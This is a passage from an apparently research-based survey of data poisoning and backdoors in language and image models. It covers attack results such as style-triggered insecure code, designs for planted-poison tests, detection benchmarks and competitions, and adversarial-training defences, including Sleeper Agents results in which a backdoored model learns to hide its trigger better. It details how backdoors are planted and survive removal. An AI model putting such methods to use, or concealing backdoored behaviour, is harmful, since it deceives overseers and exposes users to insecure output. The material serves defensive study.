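Of the five attacks, AutoBackdoor was the hardest to remove with CROW on both tasks. It ranked in the middle with pruning, and after clean fine-tuning on the hallucination task it had the lowest success rate, 68.75%. The results support the narrower claim that CROW works particularly badly against AutoBackdoor. None of the four defences removed any of the backdoors, whether an agent or a person had designed the trigger. On the recommendation task, though, some of the remaining 71% to 90% success rate comes from the model's original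 preference for McDonald's.

### A coding style as the trigger

The formatting of a programmer's code can act as a trigger. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that adjusts spacing and line breaks to fit a fixed convention without changing what the program does. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models to produce insecure code when the program they had to complete followed the conventions of Yapf, a Python formatter. Programmers who use Yapf then supply the trigger without knowing it whenever they ask such a model to complete their code. The attack is a form of model poisoning, in which the attacker publishes the finished model for others to download.

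The researchers first tried insecure code from public repositories, but they found too little of it, and it was too varied. For one common flaw, fine-tuning on such code raised the share of insecure completions only from 0.5% to 2.3%. They therefore had language models write the data. GPT-4 suggested realistic uses, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote about 119,000 short programs, and CodeQL, a scanner that looks for known flaws, separated the secure programs from the insecure ones.

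In the first round of training, the model completed about 100,000 real programs in five styles, which taught it to recognise formatting. In the second, it trained on 14,000 to 33,000 generated examples for one type of flaw. Half of them had the trigger style and an insecure completion, and the other half had neither. Many examples came in contrasting versions, which helped the model connect the flaw with the formatting rather than the task.

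The next table shows how often the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote code with the chosen flaw. The middle two columns cover real programs where the flaw could plausibly occur.

| Flaw | Generated programs, trigger | Real programs, trigger | Real programs, no trigger | Random real programs, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 95% | 91% | 6% | 47% |
| Access to the wrong files | 88% | 65% | 5% | 30% |
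| Injected system commands | 93% | 81% | 4% | 31% |
| Injected web scripts | 94% | 95% | 10% | 83% |
| Injected database commands | 67% | 35% | 1% | 1% |

The 95% in the paper's abstract comes from generated programs that resemble the training data. On real programs the attack still worked well for most flaws, but its success varied much more. The formatting usually worked better than a fixed phrase. For example, it produced injected system commands in 81% of the real programs where they could plausibly occur, compared with 46% for the phrase.

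The poisoned models also became somewhat worse at programming. The abstract gives a drop of less than 5% for the model with the unchecked-input flaw, but the detailed results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points on two standard tests. The model that allowed injected database commands dropped by 11.6 and 8.5 points.

Tran and colleagues tested removal only on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure programs had little effect on most flaws. They also tested BEEAR, a defence that uses adversarial training on the model's internal representations. Their table shows that the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time for four of the five flaws, and 57.8% of the time for injected database commands. Their text, however, states that the rate stayed above 80% for all five.

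A defender who reads the model's raw output would see a sentence about the code's formatting before each completion, which the attack relies on the surrounding software to hide. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL found the flaw, so a programmer who ran CodeQL with the same settings would catch every success in the table. CodeShield, a scanner made by Meta, missed three of the four types of flaw they tested it on.

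### Common triggers in larger training runs

None of these four methods has been shown to work in pretraining. The open models were also small by current standards. The largest had 7 billion parameters for AutoPoison, 8 billion for AdvBDGen and 14 billion for AutoBackdoor. *Poison with Style* tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but tested removal only on models with up to 7 billion. At 70 billion, its success rates on generated programs were between 72% and 95%.

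Natural triggers may behave differently in a large dataset, because clean data contain them too. In the earlier model with two weights, clean examples never included the trigger, so they did not affect the weight that stored the backdoor. If clean examples do include it, they push that weight back down. With enough training, the probability of the attacker's response to the trigger settles at

p = poisoned examples with the trigger / all examples with the trigger

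If 250 poisoned documents and 250 clean ones mention fast food, p is 50%, but if 24,750 clean ones mention it, p falls to 1%. By this reasoning, an attacker who uses a common phrase would need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, and the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found would not apply. AutoBackdoor's experiments can't settle this because they always used 1,000 clean examples, drawn at random from a general collection in which few are likely to mention fast food.

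The closest test is one of the attempts to repair the 7-billion-parameter code model. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 8,000 secure programs in five styles, roughly 1,500 of them in the trigger style. The attack's success rate for unchecked input fell from 98% to 89%, and the rates for three other flaws fell by between one and eight percentage points. But the model had already trained on about 10,000 insecure examples in that style for unchecked input alone, far more than the secure ones.

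## Testing a training pipeline by poisoning it on purpose

In a planted-poison test, the developer knows the trigger and can measure how much of the backdoor remains after each filter and stage of training. The design of the test determines what the developer can infer from the result about a real attack.

### Designing the test

Suppose a company buys fine-tuning examples from outside contractors and wants to know what a malicious contractor could do. It could run the following test:

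1. Define the attacker. In this case, the attacker can submit 200 examples, can't alter anyone else's, and doesn't know how the company filters its data.
2. Choose a harmless behaviour to stand in for one that a real attacker would want, such as recommending an invented brand of tea whenever a question mentions gardening.
3. Have a small team write the poison and keep a sealed record of the trigger, the behaviour and every poisoned example.
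4. Add the poison to an isolated copy of the data, and keep a second copy clean.
5. Run the normal filters on both copies, without telling the people who operate them which is which.
6. Train several models on each filtered copy, and at least one on the poisoned copy without filtering.
7. Put all the models through the normal later stages. After each stage, measure how often they recommend the tea in response to prompts with the trigger, with a near-miss, and with neither.
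8. Give a second team a mixture of poisoned and clean models without labels, ask which ones it suspects and why, and compare its answers with the sealed record.

The unfiltered model shows whether the poison would have worked if nothing had stopped it. Without this check, the company might credit its filters or its later training with removing a backdoor that never formed.

The clean models show what the pipeline produces without any poison. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted jailbreak triggers in open models for *BackdoorLLM*, a backdoor benchmark that shares several authors with the later AutoBackdoor. On average, a poisoned Mistral-7B complied with 89% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, but the original model complied with 83% of such requests, so the poison added little. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 90% and 16%, so the poison clearly had a large effect.

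The prompts without the trigger need similar care. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, had to recognise when a backdoor was about to act. The probes did well even on the embeddings, before the model had processed the prompt, probably because they had only learned to spot the trigger's words. When the clean prompts contained a false trigger, one that doesn't activate the backdoor, the probes did no better than random guessing on the embeddings. A test without such prompts can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

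A harmless stand-in limits the damage if something leaks, and it seems to form about as easily as a harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues report success rates of about 98% each for medical misinformation and financial fraud with 200 poisoned examples, close to AutoBackdoor's rate for recommending McDonald's. The stand-in is less useful for testing removal, because there is no reason to expect safety training that weakens a jailbreak backdoor to affect recommendations of tea. A company that worries about jailbreaks could instead train the test models to refuse questions about an innocent subject, such as chess, and plant a trigger that makes them answer.

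Repeating a full-size training run would take too much computation, so most tests have to use a smaller model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 security papers on language models and found that more than a fifth drew conclusions about models that might behave differently from the ones tested. The company can reduce this risk by testing several sizes and looking for a trend, and by running at least the fine-tuning part of the test on the model it sells. It should also record the exact version, because Evertz and colleagues found that changing the version or storing the weights at lower precision affected how well a model resisted jailbreaks.

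The people who tune the filters shouldn't see the test poison beforehand. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues found that including 20% of the test data in a model's fine-tuning set raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11.

### Acting on the results

The results are useful only if the company has decided in advance how it will respond to each one. The next table lists reasonable responses.

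| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The filters remove the poison | Keep the filters, and repeat the test with an attacker who has studied them |
| The poison passes the filters, but later training removes the backdoor | Improve the filters anyway, and repeat the test whenever the later training changes |
| The backdoor survives, and the second team finds it | Make that team's checks a condition of release |
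| The backdoor survives, and nobody finds it | Take less data from that source, read more of it by hand, or accept it only from contributors the company can identify |
| Even the unfiltered model has no backdoor | Use more or better poison, because the test hasn't challenged the defences |
| The second team suspects clean models | Require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and look for accidental flaws |

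Filters often remove only part of the poison, and the share they remove can be misleading. If a backdoor needs 250 documents and a filter removes 80% of poisoned documents at random, an attacker can supply 1,250 and expect 250 to get through. The company should repeat the test with several amounts of poison to find the smallest amount that works with the filter on.

An alarm on a clean model can reveal a real flaw. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", which are accidental shortcuts that act like backdoors. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows also show grass. An attacker could exploit such a flaw without having planted it, so the company may want to fix it.

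### Keeping the poison out of real products

The test needs its own storage and user accounts, with no permission to write to the production data. The team that wrote the poison should keep a checksum of every poisoned file so that the company can search its real datasets for stray copies. The labels identifying poisoned files belong in a separate list, because a label inside the text would make the poison too easy for the filters and the second team to detect.

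Model weights are harder to recognise once someone has copied and renamed them. The company can record which data and which earlier model each new model came from, and have its release software reject any model descended from a test run. When the test ends, the company can delete the weights and keep the data and settings it would need to train them again.

The invented brand of tea gives some further protection. No ordinary text mentions it, so if a production model ever recommends it, the test data has probably leaked. A real brand wouldn't provide this warning, and it would make the results harder to interpret. For example, the unpoisoned Llama already named McDonald's in a third of its answers.

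### How many poisons to plant

If the pipeline catches one planted poison, the company has learned little about the next. Suppose it plants n independent poisons and catches them all. If the pipeline would miss a share p of such poisons in the long run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

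For n = 59, the bound is 4.95%. In other words, a pipeline that missed 5% of poisons would catch 59 in a row less than one time in twenty. The bound rises quickly with even a single miss:

| Poisons planted | Poisons missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 59 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Before the test starts, the company should decide how many poisoned examples to plant. If it planted 59, missed one, adjusted the filter and reported only the next 59, the bound would no longer be valid.

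AutoBackdoor reports a cost of about $0.32 per attack, so generating and fine-tuning 59 cases would cost about $19. That counts only the minutes when the processor is busy. Renting the processor for the full 21 minutes of each attack, at the same hourly price, would cost about $54, and all 59 attacks would take 21 hours. Either amount is small compared with the cost of the rest of the test, which includes the later stages of training, the clean models and the second team's time.

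The calculation assumes that the poisons are independent. Training on the same poison with 59 random seeds mostly tests one poison, and if an agent writes 59 poisons from one template, many may succeed or fail together. If the 59 fall into ten families, and the poisons in each family either all succeed or all fail, the company has effectively run ten tests, and the bound is 26%.

It also has to define "caught" before it starts. A filter might count as having caught the poison if too little remains to produce a backdoor. The second team might have to name the behaviour, because naming the exact trigger is much harder and calling a model suspicious is too easy.

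Testers also need to bound the false-alarm rate. If 59 clean datasets raise no alarm, the same formula gives an upper limit of 5%. That may still be too high, because if one dataset in a thousand is poisoned, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms for each poisoned dataset, and the staff who investigate them may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Above all, the bound applies only to poisons drawn in the same way as those in the test. An attacker who designs a poison around the filter is not drawing at random, so the 5% bound can't be used to estimate that attacker's chances. Even without a new method, an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep generating poisons until one passes. If the filter misses 5% of AutoBackdoor's poisons, this would take 20 attempts on average and cost about $2 at Li and colleagues' prices, because only the poison that passes has to go through fine-tuning.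 The company can cover this case by giving some of its staff the filter and a budget to defeat it, and reporting the results separately.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks let researchers compare many attacks under the same conditions, though none of those below runs a developer's whole pipeline. *BackdoorLLM* covers more than 200 experiments with eight attacks and six models. Some of the attacks poison data, while others change a model's weights or activations directly or place misleading examples of reasoning in a prompt.

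The results show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the pairing of trigger and behaviour. One attack used a year as its trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. On Llama-2-13B, it made the model refuse harmless requests 93% of the time, but it steered the sentiment of its answers only 13% of the time. A trigger made of words spread through the prompt steered sentiment 89% of the time on the same model. A company that tested only whether a year could steer sentiment might conclude that its model was hard to poison.

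Li and colleagues also tried seven defences in *BackdoorLLM* and found them largely ineffective, particularly against jailbreak backdoors. But the attacker in the data-poisoning tests controls the fine-tuning, so those tests don't show which poisoned data a company's filters would have removed before fine-tuning.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models against two types of poisoning attack on preference learning, in eight scenarios. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the effect of size differed between model families. The attack's effect had a log-linear relationship with the poisoning rate, so the results form a straight line on a graph with one logarithmic scale. Testing a few widely spaced poisoning rates is therefore more informative than testing one.

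Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could spread to triggers absent from the poisoned data, whereas a backdoor is usually thought to respond only to its exact trigger. A broader response gives auditors more chances to notice the backdoor, but a repair aimed at the known trigger may leave others working. In a planted-poison test, prompts that nearly match the trigger would reveal this spread.

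Developers often choose training data by its effect on ordinary benchmark scores, which can help poison get into a model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that exploit this habit. In one experiment, the researchers adapted the training procedure from *PoisonBench* and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. The trigger was any mention of AI, and the poison taught the model to be negative about AI even when the user hadn't asked for an opinion. The attack success rate rose on both models tested, but their scores on an unmodified benchmark also improved, so a developer who chose data by that score would have accepted the poisoned dataset.

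The same experiment shows why a test should look at what a model writes. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the attacker's answer to the alternative:

m(x) = log p(attacker's answer | x) − log p(other answer | x)

A positive m(x) means the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's answer. The models learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts, so a test based on m(x) alone would have overstated the attack's effect.

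### Searching for backdoors without knowing the trigger

The largest blind test of backdoor detection so far is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Over several years the programme's testers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and language models with up to nine billion parameters.

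The competing research teams received labelled models for practice, then submitted detection software to the US standards agency, NIST. NIST ran the software on hidden models in virtual machines with no network access. The teams never saw the hidden models, so nobody could find a backdoor by hand and present it as the software's work. A team could submit about twice a day and gradually tune its detector to the hidden models, so NIST kept another set in reserve to check for this.

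The usual score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1, but the hidden set held only 12 models. If half were poisoned, catching all six would still leave an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate. A perfect ROC-AUC also means only that some threshold would have separated the two groups, whereas a company has to choose its threshold before it knows which models are poisoned.

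The four detectors were then tested on 12 models that NIST had left out of the round because their backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Some still did well, but the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. The language-model result comes from very few models, but it gives developers a good reason to include weak backdoors in their tests, since such backdoors can still be useful to an attacker.

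Late in the programme, the teams also competed to remove backdoors. The testers combined the two goals of removing the backdoor and keeping the model useful in a single score:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 30% while accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6. For language models, accuracy was measured on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%. If a model starts at 59%, a repair that eliminates the backdoor but leaves the model guessing still has a fidelity of 0.25 / 0.59 = 0.42. The best of the seven entries listed for language models had a fidelity of 0.52, and two entries left the models with accuracy of about 25% or below. A company that tests repairs should report the reduction in ASR and the accuracy retained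 separately, and set a minimum for each.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find backdoor triggers in language models. The organisers planted a different jailbreak trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B by poisoning 25% of the preference data. Participants knew that every model had a backdoor and that each string they submitted had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. They also had a reward model that scored the safety of answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones.

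The organisers added up the models' average scores. The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the real ones. The best of the 12 teams reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4, while five teams finished above zero. One participant found one trigger exactly and got another right except for its final punctuation mark.

Both leading entries compared the five models. All five had started from the same weights, so the tokens in a model's trigger tended to be those whose embeddings differed most from the other models'. For four of the models, the winning team used this to narrow the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62, which cut the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender would rarely have several such models to compare.

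In a planted-poison test, the second team should get only what it would have in a normal audit. A company that fine-tunes its own model has the version from before fine-tuning, so the team can fairly use it. But if the team also receives clean models from otherwise identical runs, it may find the backdoor through a comparison that would be impossible in a real audit.

For one model, the winning team also found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but drew more harmful answers than the trigger did. A company would want to know about such a string, even though it would count as a failure if the only goal were to recover the trigger. The scoring should therefore credit any input that produces the planted behaviour.

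People may also have to judge what a search tool has found. In another 2024 competition, an image classifier contained 16 backdoors, and researchers from TrojAI entered a tool that reconstructs a trigger as a picture and describes it in words. A hundred people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With the tool's pictures, 92% of them recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture that had covered the whole image. A team that tested the tool only with patches would have thought it much more useful than it was.

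### Whether planted backdoors resemble real ones

Reese and colleagues write that attackers have used few of these methods widely, so there is little to compare planted backdoors with. But the public tests show several ways planting can make a backdoor unusually easy to find.

Backdoors planted for testing may be stronger than those a real attacker could plant. The competition's organisers chose a poisoning rate of 25% to make sure that every backdoor worked, and TrojAI's testers discarded weak ones. An attacker on the open web could supply only a tiny share of the training data, and might end up with a weaker backdoor, like those on which some of the TrojAI detectors failed.

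The position of the attacker's response in the poisoned text also affects how well linear probes work. In the probe experiments, when the response immediately followed the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the response appeared at a random point later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. A tester would naturally write the first kind of example, but poisoned text scattered across web pages may look more like the second.

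Most tests on language models also plant the backdoor by fine-tuning a publicly available model, because training a new one takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues found that this makes backdoors easier to detect by examining weights, since the detector can look for odd changes from the original model. If the poison was present from the start of pretraining, there is no clean original to compare against. Good results on fine-tuned backdoors are therefore weak evidence about the kind of attack Souly and colleagues studied.

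Some of these differences can make the test harder for the defender than a real attack. A harmless stand-in may survive safety training that would have weakened a real jailbreak backdoor. A real attacker may also make mistakes that a careful test team would avoid, such as using the same odd phrase in every document.

A company can't match its planted backdoors to an unknown attack, but it can vary their triggers, behaviours and strengths, and the stages of training at which it plants them. It can also reserve at least one planting method that nobody used while developing the defences. TrojAI's detectors were often very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so the company should vary those too. If the pipeline catches backdoors planted by the familiar methods but misses those planted by the reserved one, the company has probably fitted its defences to its own tests.

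### Who has to run such tests

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend checks on where data and models come from, filters while the model is running, and continuous monitoring. They do not specify what form the tests should take.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, once the Act's rules for them apply, to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. The article neither requires nor mentions planting poison to test those measures. A company could try to comply through strict control of its data sources alone, although a planted-poison test would give it much better evidence that the controls work.

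## Whether adversarial training protects against poisoning

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs it will meet after release. Some poisons are also small alterations, made to the training images instead of the test images, so the same defence might work against both. There is a proof that adversarial training can protect against one kind of poisoning.

### A bound for small changes

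Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, considered an attacker who wants a classifier to do badly on ordinary test data. The attacker can move each training input by at most ε but leaves its correct label alone. If x is an original input and x̂ its poisoned version, then for any network f

E [ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ E [ max over x′ within ε of x̂ of L(f(x′), y) ]

The left side is the average loss on clean data. The right side is the average worst-case loss on the poisoned data, which is what adversarial training reduces. The proof takes three steps:

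1. The attacker moved x by at most ε to produce x̂, so x also lies within ε of x̂.
2. The worst case within ε of x̂ is at least as bad as any other input in that range, including x. The worst-case loss is therefore at least the loss on x.
3. This is true of every example, so it is also true of the average.

A developer who lowers the worst-case loss on poisoned data therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss, without seeing the clean data. In practice, PGD may miss the worst input, which makes the bound look lower than it is. The bound also compares averages over distributions, so a network that has only memorised its training pictures may still do badly on new ones.

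The proof doesn't cover many attacks, including changed labels and changes larger than ε. It also doesn't cover added documents, such as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, because an added document has no clean original nearby. Even an attacker who stays within ε can plant a backdoor, because a test picture with a trigger isn't clean data. An attacker who wants one photograph of a bird misclassified hardly affects the average error, since one mistake in 10,000 test pictures raises it by only 0.01 percentage points.

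The experiments are consistent with the proof where it applies. Tao and colleagues poisoned the whole CIFAR-10 training set with changes of up to 8/255 and tested a ResNet-18 network on clean images, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each picture altered to resemble another class to a trained network | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
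| One such alteration shared by each class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One random pattern for each class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Alterations from a specially trained network (L2C) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training on poisoned data reached nearly the same accuracy as it would have on clean data. Random noise of the same size helped little, so the search for the worst change to each input was essential. But a developer who uses the defence on data that turns out to be clean loses about nine percentage points of accuracy without any benefit.

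The random patterns took only about six seconds to make, compared with about five days for L2C, yet an ordinary network learned to rely on them and ignored the object in the picture.

Tao and colleagues explain the protection with a simplified classifier. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each input has one strong feature, which averages 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and 40,000 weak ones, which average 0.01 and −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses every feature is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 can reverse its meaning, and the best classifier for the poisoned data is right only 9% of the time on clean data. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 makes the classifier ignore the weak features, because an attacker could always reverse them. With the strong feature alone, it is right 84% of the time.

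The developer may not need to match the attacker's limit. In another set of tests, which measured the total size of each change, the poison had a limit of 0.5, but the defence worked best with limits between about 0.1 and 0.4. A defence limit that was too small left the attack working, and one that was too large slightly reduced accuracy.

Choosing the wrong kind of change can matter more. One dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of each CIFAR-10 photograph, and ordinary networks learn to use only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on it without success. Because Tao and colleagues knew which half of the picture was misleading, they could let the inner attack change the digit freely but not the photograph. Accuracy on pictures with scrambled digits rose from 49% to 91%.

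### Poisons designed against adversarial training

The bound left open how much damage an attacker could do while staying within it. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack called EntF against adversarially trained networks. Earlier poisons mostly planted weak, misleading features, which networks learn to ignore during adversarial training. EntF instead tries to make the features of different classes overlap. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each training picture away from the centre of its own class in a network's internal features, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

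On CIFAR-10, with both attacker and defender limited to perturbations of 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 13.31 percentage points. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the effect of existing methods and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. By that measure, a developer who trained only on a trusted sixth of the images would get about the same accuracy as one who trained on the full poisoned set.

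The bound still holds, because the attacker stayed within the defender's limit, but it becomes uninformative. Making the classes overlap raises the worst-case loss, which raises the bound. The bound is high even without poison. Madry's 2018 network misclassifies 56% of CIFAR-10 test pictures under attack at this limit, and a 56% bound on the error rate would allow clean accuracy to fall to 44%. If Wen's network started at about 85%, like the one Tao and colleagues trained, the attack left it at about 72%, well above 44%.

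EntF also affects ordinary training, though less severely than older poisons do. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), an undefended network trained on EntF's images reached 83.1% accuracy. A developer might therefore do better against EntF without adversarial training. Wen and colleagues say that a hybrid attack can poison both kinds of training at once, in which case avoiding adversarial training would not solve the problem.

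Much of the later work comes from people who want to stop others from using their data. They call their altered pictures "unlearnable examples", but for a developer who trains on them, they are poison. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a method that left an adversarially trained network with 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original pictures. That baseline seems to be ordinary training on clean data. If so, part of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy even without poison.

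*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) describes an attack, MI-UE, that was the strongest tested against ordinary training and against adversarial training with limits of 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255. At 4/255 it matched the best earlier method. An older attack in the same comparison, TUE, cut accuracy to 11% in ordinary training but left it at 84% to 92% in adversarial training. So adversarial training stops some poisons almost completely, but a developer can't assume that an attacker will use one of those.

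An attacker may also want to make the network less robust. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) studies poisons that leave a network vulnerable to altered inputs even after adversarial training with the usual limit, ε. Tao's bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only clean inputs. The same three steps give a bound on robustness if the developer doubles the limit. An altered test input can be ε away from the clean original, which can be another ε away from the poisoned version, so the inner attack has to search within 2ε.

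A developer who keeps a trusted test set can detect a loss of accuracy and try other ways of training, but this check doesn't help against a backdoor or an attack that targets a single chosen picture.

### Training with poison made inside the loop

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to those hidden attacks. Their inner attack makes poison instead of altered test inputs. For each batch of training pictures, the developer does the following:

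1. Put each picture at random into a poison group, with a probability of three in four, or into a target group.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Alter the poison group slightly so that training on it would push the current network towards giving the targets that wrong label. The main experiments used gradient matching for this.
4. Update the network on the whole batch, with every picture keeping its original label.

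The network is therefore trained to classify the targets correctly despite poison aimed at them. The targets change from batch to batch because the developer doesn't know which picture a real attacker has chosen. Unlike the attacker, the developer can compute the poison on the actual network instead of a stand-in, so five steps of gradient matching were enough, compared with 250 in the original attack.

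Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials of each attack on image networks. In the table, "last layer" means the victim started from a trained network and retrained only its final layer.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defence trained on the same attack | Defence trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | whole network, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
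| Bullseye Polytope | whole network, already trained | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected the networks from the other attacks, sometimes better than training against those attacks directly. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs make poisoned pictures resemble the target in the network's internal features. A defended network that the researchers examined treated such pictures as mislabelled members of the target's class, whereas the attacker had wanted it to place the target in the class given by the poisoned pictures' labels.

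The attackers in these tests knew the defence and, where possible, trained their own stand-in models with it. They had also designed the defence, though several of them had invented the gradient-matching attack too. When an attack fails in all 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 14%, by the formula used earlier for planted poisons.

Against gradient matching, the defence lengthened a training run from 16 minutes to more than four hours and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. A sixteenfold increase in training time is tolerable for a small image network but not for pretraining a large language model.

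Ordinary adversarial training lost much more accuracy than training on poison made in the loop. In a test with Bullseye Polytope, ordinary adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to 5% but left accuracy at 78% with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 59% with 16/255. Training on poison made in the loop cut the success rate to 10% and kept accuracy at 89%. This result depended heavily on the share of each batch that went into the poison group. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time when the share was one half, and 90% of the time when it was one quarter. Two filters stopped the attack completely in the same test, with better accuracy and in about a quarter of the time, but the setting favoured them because the poisoned pictures clustered together.

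A patch used as a trigger is harder to defend against in this way, because the inner attack has to search over everything a patch could contain. In each of two attacks, the researchers placed a small patch on 5% of the training pictures. Without a defence, the attack using a noisy checkerboard succeeded 70% of the time and the one using a browser's logo 80%. Searching for the worst patch during training took six hours and lowered the checkerboard's success rate only to 63%, while the logo's stayed at 80%. Pasting in random noise lowered the rates to 30% for the checkerboard and 66% for the logo. Pasting in a piece of another training picture lowered both to 26% and added no time. The search evidently did worse because it was poor at finding the patches that mattered.

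### When robustness makes backdoors easier

Adversarial training against altered test inputs can make a backdoor easier to plant. Weng and colleagues, in *On the Trade-off Between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that image networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples.

This may be because the patch changes pixels far more than the inner attack can. A patch that turns black pixels white changes them by the full range of brightness, while an inner attack with a limit of 8/255 can undo only about 3% of that. Adversarial training teaches the network to rely less on faint cues, which the inner attack can reverse, and more on strong ones, such as a bold patch that always appears with the same label.

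*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, which first appeared in 2022, attributes the conflicting findings to narrow test conditions and varies both the trigger and the inner attack. Patch triggers became much less effective when the inner attack moved parts of the image around, and accuracy fell only slightly. Triggers spread faintly over the whole image became less effective under the usual small changes to each pixel. Adversarial changes also worked better than random ones or blending pairs of images.

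Developers can therefore avoid the trade-off that Weng and colleagues found, but doing so depends on matching the inner attack to the trigger. A developer who trains only against small changes in brightness, the standard choice, prepares for faint triggers but may make bold ones easier to plant.

### Removing a backdoor from a language model

Researchers have mostly used adversarial training on language models after poisoning, to remove an existing backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tried this in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of deliberately backdoored models. They searched for prompts that made a model misbehave without its trigger, then trained it to respond properly to them. The model stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers suggest that the training taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor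 harder to notice.

The earlier model with two weights shows how this can happen. The weight b affects every prompt, while w acts only when the trigger is present. If the search never finds the trigger, every correction lowers b and leaves w unchanged.

Latent adversarial training might avoid this problem because it changes the model's activations directly. In the two-weight model, this is like setting t to 1 without knowing which words normally set it, and each correction then lowers w as well. If the backdoor starts out working 95% of the time and the step size is again 0.1, about 20 corrections reduce that rate to 50% and about 125 reduce it to 5%. In a real network, the search may find another way to produce the bad behaviour and leave the backdoor's own mechanism unchanged.

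Methods of this kind have had mixed results against the backdoors described earlier. Latent adversarial training greatly weakened AdvBDGen's backdoors in 2026. But CROW, which perturbs a model's embeddings during fine-tuning, did badly against those from AutoBackdoor in 2025. Most of the insecure-code backdoors in *Poison with Style* (2026) also survived BEEAR.

These methods differ in more than their triggers, so the results don't show why one worked and the others didn't. One possible reason is that AdvBDGen's backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, a behaviour developers train against anyway. Searching the activations removes the need to know the trigger, but the developer still has to specify which behaviour is bad.

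### Rapid Poison and attacks on the loop itself

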